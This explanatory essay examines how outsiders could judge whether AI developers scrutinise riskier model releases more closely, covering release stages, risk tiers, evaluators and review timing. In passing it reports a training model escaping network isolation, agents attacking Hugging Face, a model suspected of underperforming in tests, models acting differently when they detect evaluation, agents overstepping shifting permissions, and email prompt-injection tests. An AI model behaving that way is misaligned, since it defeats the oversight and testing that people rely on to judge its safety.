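# Testing from outside whether AI developers review riskier releases more closely

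## How AI releases are reviewed, and the question outsiders ask

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model before releasing it to the public. Their staff check whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it stays within the limits people set for it. Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. For instance, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model at the danger level it calls High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to deploy it.

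Under such policies, a model that could do more harm is supposed to get closer review and stronger safeguards. Most of the review happens inside the company, though, and journalists, customers and academics see only some dates, a few names and a published document. They want to know whether riskier releases really get more scrutiny than safer ones. This is hard to tell from the outside, partly because the formal promises are largely about safeguards, and a company could add strong safeguards to a dangerous model after a hasty review.

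### One release, step by step

GPT-6.2 Astra is a convenient example because OpenAI published a long document about the model on 17 November 2026 and, a day later, an account of how it takes models from training to the public. That account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes three stages. During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly. A model has to pass a safety review to move up a stage. Other developers differ in the details, and in practice the steps below overlap.

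The developer first trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, on a huge body of text (pre-training), then having it attempt tasks and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). The public normally learns neither when a training run began nor when it ended, though interruptions are occasionally reported. OpenAI called an 11-day halt after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. More may become visible in time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement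 learning run, and presents full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as a goal to build towards.

Developers save checkpoints, copies of a model at particular points in its training, and testers often start on these before the final model exists. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) had access to checkpoints of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from different stages of training for several months before deployment. The versions they tested in the early weeks were therefore slightly different from the one the public got. Readers of a test result often cannot tell how much the tested checkpoint differed from the released model, or on which day the review began. As one remedy, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*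 (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor, and that the waiting period run from that date.

The developer runs its own tests throughout. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment as examples of the timing that safety policies set out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes some of the tests for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, OpenAI gives the model code and logs from failed research experiments and asks it to find the cause of the failure. In another, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model. The public gets scores, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the detail on how the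 developer arrived at them as often scant.

Employees usually work with the model well before anyone outside does. A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6: during late-stage training, the company deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Internal use carries its own risks. According to IT之家, OpenAI staff can let an internally deployed model reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Internal deployment is also the step outsiders know least about. They normally read about it afterwards, in a section of the document that accompanies the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that transparency about external releases is growing, but that little has been published on the factors and procedures behind internal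 deployment decisions. It cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack governance mechanisms for these decisions.

Then, or at the same time, government institutes, nonprofits or specialist firms get access as external evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the firm Irregular tested the new Astra's hacking abilities, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research looked at biology. The developer's document gives the public the evaluators' names and a summary. Some evaluators post their full reports, but evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what a report must include or may leave out. The contract can also limit what they publish. Apollo Research is one of four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models from the inside, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see checkpoints, source code and training data. Mowshowitz quotes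 Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Once it has the results, the developer assigns the model a risk tier, a level of danger defined in the developer's framework. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for two other categories. Outsiders see the tier and a summary of the reasons for it.

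Next comes sign-off, the approval that a named person or body must give. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can read this procedure, but for a particular release they normally see only that the model came out, not the minutes, any dissent or the date of approval.

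The developer then publishes a system card, usually on the day of release, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards, and includes a change log. The log is useful because cards change. Mowshowitz, for example, noticed that OpenAI softened a passage on AI self-improvement on launch day. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a review from the system card, which the developer writes itself.

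The release comes last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates "system deployment", which makes a model available for real-world use with tools and an interface, from "model release", which gives others the base model through downloadable weights or a programming interface. For a question about scrutiny, this distinction matters less than who gets access, so "release" can mean any act that makes a model, or a new version of one, available outside the developer, whether to everyone or to selected users. Some models are never released. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and developers normally publish no system card for a model they keep internal.

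### What review intensity is, and three things it is not

Review intensity combines the effort and time spent examining a model before the developer deploys it with the examiners' independence and their power to stop the release. Effort means people's working days and computing resources. Time runs from the first version fit for testing to the decision on release. Independence is whether the examiners can displease the company without harming their own interests. Even METR, a respected evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations with them cordial, NPR reports. Power to stop a release is whether an examiner's objection would hold it up or only be recorded.

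These four have no common unit. Suppose one developer's own staff examine a model for thirty days and can only advise, while at another company an outside body gets ten days and a veto. Deciding which review is more intense requires deciding how many days a veto is worth. One review is clearly more intense than another if it rates higher on at least one of the four and lower on none. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how someone chose to weight them.

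*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside testing by access to the model, information about it and the time frame. Access runs from black-box, where evaluators send queries and read the answers, to white-box, where they can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capabilities calls for some access to internals and substantial information, and full access suits a step-change or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results. The paper proposes how scrutiny should grow with stakes, meaning the harm a release could plausibly cause, but does not show whether scrutiny grows that way in practice.

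People easily mistake three other things for the intensity of a review, the most important being its quality. A long review can still be poor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that test environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that a model which notices a test may change its behaviour. In one study, OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests kept some value for comparing models. But a developer that spent an extra month on tests its model could recognise would have reviewed the model more intensely and perhaps learned no more about it. Extra examiners can also disagree. For example, OpenAI's biology tests showed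 little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model held back during testing, though he presents this as a guess.

The length of a system card doesn't show how closely the developer reviewed the release either. A card may be long because much of its content is routine or because it covers several models, and it may be short because an earlier card contains much of the relevant material. For example, OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and an addendum's length depends mostly on how much the main card already covers.

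The strictness of the outcome is separate from the intensity of the review. Reviewers can reject a model after one afternoon of alarming results, or approve it without restrictions after two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, for general use, blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, is more permissive, so one body of testing led to two outcomes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version of Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocking gives an outsider no grounds to infer a drop in scrutiny. The power to stop a release counts as part of review intensity even if nobody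 uses it, but a decision to stop one is an outcome.

### Four shapes the relation could take

Suppose four developers each release six models, A to F, and someone has scored the stakes of each model from 1 to 6. A and B fall below any risk tier, C and D are High, and E and F are Critical. For simplicity, review intensity is measured in working days. All the numbers are invented.

| Developer's pattern | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | E (5) | F (6) |
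|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Step at each tier | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| No relation | 200 | 210 | 190 | 200 | 190 | 210 |
| Fall | 280 | 270 | 230 | 190 | 140 | 90 |

Each developer spends 1,200 days in total, so a company's overall testing effort gives no clue to its pattern.

In the steady rise, each extra point of stakes adds 40 days. A developer would produce this pattern by judging each model individually and looking harder at more worrying ones, whatever their tier. The step pattern is closer to what safety frameworks suggest, because obligations change when a model crosses a threshold. In that pattern, B and C are one point of stakes and 100 days apart, while C and D are also one point apart but have the same number of days. So finding that two High models got the same review is not evidence against a developer that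 promised stepped review.

Correlation, the usual statistical summary, barely separates these two patterns. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 1.00 for the steady rise and 0.96 for the steps. To tell the patterns apart, an outsider has to compare models within the same tier, which requires a ranking of stakes finer than the tiers.

A developer that used the same checklist and the same team for every model would take about the same time to review each one, give or take ten days, so review time would show no relation to risk. Such reviews need not be careless, since 200 days might be ample for model A, but the developer's claim to look harder at dangerous models would be false.

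Critics fear the fall, in which review time shrinks as models become more capable. A more capable model is worth more, so each week of delay costs more, especially when a rival is about to launch, and the reviews that ought to be longest come under the most pressure to end. A 2025 press report that OpenAI had cut its testing time added to that worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, though he thinks companies can also raise each other's standards by setting an example. OpenAI's leaders, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), say that pausing work on their most capable models put them at a competitive disadvantage, and that they make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply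 comparable standards. The pauses of autumn 2026 are weak evidence against the fall. Companies that always gave way to competition would not have paused, but these companies chose to announce their pauses, and a pause in training does not show how long anyone examined the models that were released.

### The argument an outsider would need

Suppose an outsider collects the public traces of review for a set of releases and finds that they increase with stakes. These traces are how long the review took, how much time outside testers had, the approvals required and the documentation published. The outsider needs four premises to conclude from this that scrutiny scales with stakes.

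1. Outsiders can rank releases by stakes.
2. The public traces track review intensity.
3. The published cases represent all cases.
4. Other causes of longer or shorter reviews stay constant across the releases compared.

If all four premises hold, a rise in the traces shows that riskier releases get closer scrutiny, but not that the scrutiny is sufficient. A developer that went from two days of testing to four would pass even if four days were too few. The following sections test the premises in turn, and none is safe to assume.

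The ranking becomes unreliable if it uses the developer's own tiers, because the tier is a result of the review. OpenAI first announced that its earlier model GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then reported that the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and concluded that the model did. If OpenAI had investigated less, it might have left the model a tier lower. Lighter reviews would then tend to produce lower tiers, and the data would show review effort rising with tier even if the length of a review had nothing to do with the true stakes.

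The second premise has the weaknesses described above. Days on a calendar include days when nobody tested anything, and pages include boilerplate.

The invented table shows how much the third can matter. If the developer with no relation between stakes and review publishes nothing about B and E, the four remaining releases have a correlation of 0.59. An outsider would report a fair sign of scaling where there is none, even if the developer never lied. Gaps can also mislead in the other direction, if the models that worry reviewers most are never released.

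Release timing is the most obvious other reason one model might get a heavier review than another. OpenAI says it has tightened its requirements for training, testing and deploying models since its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Later models also tend to be more capable, so if GPT-6.2 Astra got a heavier review than a model from the spring, the reason may be its capabilities or the tighter requirements. A clean comparison would need two models with different stakes, released by the same developer at the same time, and one such pair seems to exist. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra together with GPT-6.2 Sol and judged that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol did not. But it described both in one system card, so the two models have the same card length and publication date, which are two of the traces an outsider would most like to compare.

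## Ranking releases by how dangerous they are

An outsider could rank releases by how dangerous they are using three kinds of public information: the developer's own risk tiers, capability scores from other organisations, and the rules on who can use the model and how. These often produce different rankings.

### What the tiers mean

OpenAI assigns its High and Critical tiers separately for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up the development of further AI. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets or automating the search for useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity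 in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help with known severe threats. It is rated Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

Anthropic has its own labels for model capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

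Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 tiers seem to correspond only loosely to OpenAI's High and Critical. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on a novel bioweapon, but places it below CB-2 because it does not replace most world-class expertise. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to helping an expert, so the same evidence might count for more under it. The tiers therefore can't reliably rank one company's models against another's.

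The table lists tier assignments from 2026. Those for GPT-6.2 come from Mowshowitz, who quotes the system card, and from InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a news report in Russian. The others come from the companies' system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its card for the GPT-5.6 family.

| Date (2026) | Models | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
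|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | High | Below High |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | Test results, no tier in the card's summary | CB-1, not CB-2 | Below Anthropic's own threshold |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | High | High | Below High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | High | High | Below High |
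| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

OpenAI's nine models can be ranked without deciding whether a cyber tier outweighs a biology tier, because no model in the table is ahead of another in one category and behind it in a different one. They fall into three levels, with GPT-6.2 Astra alone at the top, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the middle, and the other six at the bottom.

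Three steps make a very coarse scale, though. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models a meaningful step up in cybersecurity but kept them at High, where GPT-5.3-Codex had been since February. Anthropic similarly kept Mythos 5 below its CB-2 biology threshold, but wrote that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams, each a biologist and an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. In another exercise, five teams planned catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. Ranking by tier alone would put Mythos 5 level with models that were far below the CB-2 threshold.

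### How the review shapes the tier

Suppose a developer has four equally dangerous models, each of which would break into a well-defended browser after 40 hours of trying. The developer tests them for 10, 20, 50 and 80 hours, for reasons unrelated to danger. The two shorter tests find no break-in, so the developer rates those models High. The two longer tests find one, so it rates those models Critical. An outsider who averages the testing times gets 15 hours for the High models and 65 for the Critical ones, and wrongly concludes that the developer tests more dangerous models over four times as long. The developer was actually careless with the two High models, which it tested too briefly to find the break-in.

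The real tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to this. OpenAI's experts gave the model a browser to attack and supervised it for safety without offering it any ideas. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. If OpenAI had stopped after a day, it would have recorded no browser exploit, though it would still have had other evidence, since the model broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The outside firm Irregular ran its own tests and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The case for Critical would have been much weaker with Irregular's results alone.

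Scoring choices also affect how dangerous a model appears. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model is High in biology. On raw scores, GPT-6 Astra cleared the thresholds for two. But it had refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training does not hide what a model knows. With that adjustment, Astra cleared three. A hurried reviewer who used the raw scores would have had less reason to rate the model High.

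In the GPT-6 Astra review, OpenAI also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biology with three new ones, whose preliminary thresholds drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. "Below Critical" therefore meant something somewhat different in September than it had in July.

A developer may also put a model in a higher tier because it is unsure how dangerous the model is. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it decided that it could not rule the level out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's warning tests, which OpenAI regards as necessary for High but not sufficient. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had tied with it on one of these tests and scored 87% against 90% on another, but OpenAI had placed it a tier lower because it judged the model not consistent enough for High.

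Anthropic says that when it already has the safeguards a higher level would require, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible, because the answer would change little. But it means that a cautious company can reach a high tier by assuming the worst, adding the safeguards and measuring less. Its high-tier models would then get lighter capability testing, and a developer that behaved well would look as if it scrutinised dangerous models less. So tiers can understate as well as exaggerate how closely review tracks risk, depending on what the developer does when it is unsure.

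Tiers are most useful when a provisional tier comes before the heavier review. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical tier for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, expanded tests of its safeguards and said it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations. It released the model 27 days later. The provisional tier still depended on testing, but only on the first few days, so the length of the later review could not have affected it.

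### Scores from other organisations

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts every company's models on the same scale, which the tiers cannot do. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on it. A developer cannot lower its score on the index by cutting its own safety tests short.

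However, the index measures general ability, which is only loosely related to danger. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol score very close to each other on the version OpenAI calculates itself, but they differ substantially on several other tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking directly, which is closer to what an outsider wants. It placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cybersecurity, but Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz read the various tests as showing a moderate gain. Whether November's Astra ranks above September's in cybersecurity or level with it depends on whose tests one uses. UK AISI and Irregular also depend on developers for early access, so an outsider will tend to have the best evidence on the models that developers opened up most. If models without scores also tend to get lighter reviews, leaving them out of the ranking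 removes the cases the outsider is looking for.

Specialised benchmarks help most within a tier. These are OpenAI's figures for four of its models:

| Share of tasks or points achieved | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn known browser-engine flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| SEC-bench Pro: find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
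| Sandbox Bench: break runtimes, file parsers and network proxies | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Luna is clearly weaker than the two Sols, though all three are in the High tier. Ranking models within a tier like this could show whether scrutiny rises steadily with danger or only in steps between tiers. The scores don't show which Sol is stronger, because the newer model leads on ExploitBench and the older one on SEC-bench Pro.

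Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench leaves little or no room for a better model to score higher, and OpenAI suspects that old vulnerabilities in the training data inflate the results. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of these, GPT-6 Sol on 5.5% and Luna on none.

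### Who can use the model

How much harm a release could do depends partly on how many people can use the model and what it will do for them. The narrowest releases give access only to vetted users. General access lets anyone who signs up or pays use the model, but the developer can still monitor use and withdraw it. With open weights, people run their own copies, which the developer can't monitor or withdraw.

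Access can matter as much as capability. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of an attack) with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the access given to approved security workers in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The tier was Critical in both cases.

The tier also stays fixed while the audience grows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited group of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and the API within days. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had extended the safeguards for High cyber capability from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them.

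Ranking releases by audience alone gives misleading results, though. A developer that finds something alarming in a review is likely to restrict the release, so the most closely examined models would have the fewest users. An outsider who equated a small audience with low stakes would then conclude that riskier releases get less scrutiny. It works better to rank models by capability and then adjust for the form of release. Of two models with similar abilities, the one open to more people with fewer restrictions has the higher stakes.

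### Fixing the order before the review

It is circular to use the results of a review to judge how much review was due. An outsider can avoid much of this circularity by ranking each model on what was known before its review began. In the invented example, all four models might have had predecessors at the same level. The outsider would then rank them equally and see that danger did not explain why review time ranged from 10 to 80 hours.

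The predecessor's results are the easiest evidence to use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rated the model below High in cybersecurity and wrote that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. GPT-5.2-Codex also stayed below High. Before the review of GPT-5.3-Codex, an outsider could therefore have written down "just below High, expected to cross", and no later decision about how long to test the model could have changed that entry.

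This method has two weaknesses. The predecessor's tier also came from a review, so if a developer had always tested lightly, each model's low tier would give the next model a low rank. The method also misses jumps in capability from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol both followed GPT-5.6 models rated High, so they would rank equally, although one succeeded nearly six times as often as the other on the recent vulnerabilities.

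Training scale can separate such cases. A model trained with far more computing power is likely to be more capable, and the safety reviewers have no influence over the amount used. Companies seldom publish that amount, so outsiders have to rely on estimates or rough substitutes such as price. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) for GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which suggests that Astra costs much more to run. But a ranking by price would put Sol well below Astra in cybersecurity, where both are rated Critical.

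A ranking from before the review is therefore crude, but its errors mostly make a real link between stakes and scrutiny look weaker than it is. Ranking by the developer's tiers can create a link where there is none. If scrutiny rises with stakes under both rankings, circularity is an unlikely explanation. If it rises only under the developer's tiers, circularity is a serious possibility, but the earlier ranking may also be too crude to detect a real link.

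### One model released in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has extra filters. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is for vetted users. The same is true of their 5.1 successors. In Anthropic's apps, Fable's filters pass requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Mythos went first to partners in Project Glasswing, who defend important software.

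Whether Mythos or Fable is more dangerous depends on the harm in question. Mythos can give each user more help with a cyberattack, but it has few users and Anthropic knows who they are. Fable gives each user less help, but far more people can try to get past its filters. Anthropic judges that breaking its cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

Fable may well rank higher on the risk that the model itself does something harmful. General release added two such risks to Anthropic's assessment, that the model could undermine research at other AI developers and that it could undermine decisions inside major governments. The risk of theft makes no difference to the ranking, because someone who stole the weights would have the unfiltered model whichever version the public was using. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of stealing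 them.

An outsider should therefore count Fable and Mythos as one model for the review of capabilities and as two releases for the review of safeguards. Treating them as two independent cases would count the same biology tests twice. If the outsider also gave them different ranks, the data would wrongly show two levels of danger with identical scrutiny.

### Two models released together

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, which makes them nearly a clean comparison. But their risk tiers differ only for AI self-improvement, and the difference in danger may be small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Because tiers divide a gradual scale at a threshold, two models close to that threshold can get different labels while being nearly equally dangerous.

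Self-improvement is also an awkward category for ranking releases. One danger OpenAI describes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, is that a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results or planting weaknesses in research software. OpenAI faces that danger as soon as its own researchers start using the model, before any customer does. The extra tier is therefore a better reason for closer review before internal deployment than before release, and outsiders see much less of internal deployment.

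The September pair has the opposite strengths. GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Sol was High, and a wide gap in test scores supports the difference. But OpenAI documented Sol 19 days after Astra, in an appendix to Astra's system card, so a lighter review of Sol might reflect what OpenAI had learned from testing Astra as well as Sol's lower risk.

The names are no guide either. GPT-6 Sol was High in cybersecurity in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol was Critical in November.

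### Small updates to dangerous models

Releases can be ranked by absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is, or by added risk, meaning how much danger the release brings that was not there before. Suppose a company rates each model's danger from 0 to 100. It updates a model rated 90, and the new version is rated 91. It also replaces a model rated 40 with one rated 60. The update ranks first by absolute risk, but the replacement ranks first by added risk because it adds 20 points and the update adds 1.

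In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 models that were already in use and kept the safeguards from the original system card. An outsider who ranked the update by absolute risk would expect a full review and might see a short one as negligent. If the outsider ranks it by added risk instead, a short review is about right, provided that someone checked that the change was small.

A release can also add risk without a new model. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run GPT-6 Astra continuously, each with its own cloud computer, and handle email and recurring work. Dots inherited Astra's tiers, so an outsider who looked only at tiers would see no difference between dots and the Astra that was already on sale. OpenAI concentrated its new tests on what had changed. In 100 simulated runs it sent the agents 50,000 emails, about a third of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In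 another test, an agent worked through a series of related tasks while its permissions shifted, often without the user saying so. Raising the number of tasks in between from five to ten increased the rate of moderate overstepping from 8.6% to 19.7%.

Companies attach different duties to absolute risk and added risk. OpenAI's tiers, which determine the required safeguards, are based on absolute risk. Anthropic describes the overall risk from all its models in periodic Risk Reports and uses each system card to explain how the new model changes that risk. It must publish a new analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. So an outsider should compare safeguards with absolute risk, and the amount of new testing mostly with added risk.

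Ranking releases by added risk can miss small increases that accumulate. Ten updates that each add two points add 20 in total, as much as the replacement in the example, but a developer that compared each update only with the one before could approve them all with little scrutiny. Measuring from the last version that had a full review solves this. Anthropic's rule partly does this, because an update cannot become the new baseline unless the company has publicly analysed its risks.

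## How long a review lasts

After ranking releases by danger, an outsider has to find out how much review each one got. Time seems the easiest measure, because it requires only two dates. If developers review riskier models more closely, the number of days between those dates should rise with the risk. Several dates could be used, but developers publish few of them, and the choice of dates can reverse the result.

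### Where the clock starts and stops

In an invented example, a developer starts testing an early checkpoint of a model on 1 March and finishes training on 10 April. Employees begin using the model on 15 April, selected customers get it on 1 May, and everyone else gets it on 1 June. The table shows how many days the review lasted for different choices of start and end dates.

| Clock starts | Stops at internal deployment | Stops at limited release | Stops at general release |
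|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, 1 March | 45 | 61 | 92 |
| Final checkpoint, 10 April | 5 | 21 | 52 |
| First internal use, 15 April | 0 | 16 | 47 |

A critic could say that this review lasted five days and the developer could say three months, and both would be right. Even if every review is measured between the same two events, the choice of events can change which release appears to have had the longer review. Suppose a second, less dangerous model also reaches the public on 1 June, but its developer started testing on 1 April and finished training on 5 April. The riskier model's review was longer if counted from the first checkpoint (92 days against 61) but shorter if counted from the final one (52 days against 57).

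The best end point for measuring a review's length depends on the harm. If the concern is public misuse, testing can usefully continue until release. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do unacceptable harm while only the developer is using it, and that even storing its weights is a security risk because someone could steal them. Tests for those dangers come too late if they finish after employees have started using the model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Of the table's nine figures, only those in the first column measure time that protects against harm from internal use.

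Even "first internal use" can mean several things. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) discusses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. A small team may have had the same model well before then.

annawang's November 2026 proposal, which would have developers register each checkpoint with an auditor, lists three questions that any rule on review time has to settle in advance: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks, and when it starts. The wait could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the model the developer eventually deploys. If it starts at the first, a developer could let the wait run out on an early, weaker version. If it starts at the final one, any late correction would restart the wait. The third option avoids both problems, but someone has to judge which checkpoints are similar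 enough.

In the version annawang prefers, the wait applies to each checkpoint separately. Employees could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after its registration, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training in the meantime, because blocking training of the next checkpoint would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait might need to get longer because some problems, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together, take longer to surface in more capable models. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small updates could skip it.

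### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The best-known public claim about review time came from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and that the testing had become less thorough. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 underwent six months of testing, while testers had days for o3, a newer and more capable model. One current tester called the change reckless and said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

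OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed it to the company's newly updated safety framework.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. The six months is how long a model was under test, and the days are how long testers had to evaluate one. A model could spend months in testing while each group of testers had a week with it. If so, comparing the figures would exaggerate the fall in review time.

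OpenAI's reply could explain why testing took less time, but some complaints were about which tests the company ran and on which models. To find out how much a model could help with biological weapons, a tester can fine-tune it, or train it further on specialist data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Automating tests doesn't explain leaving one out. OpenAI said that no rule required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

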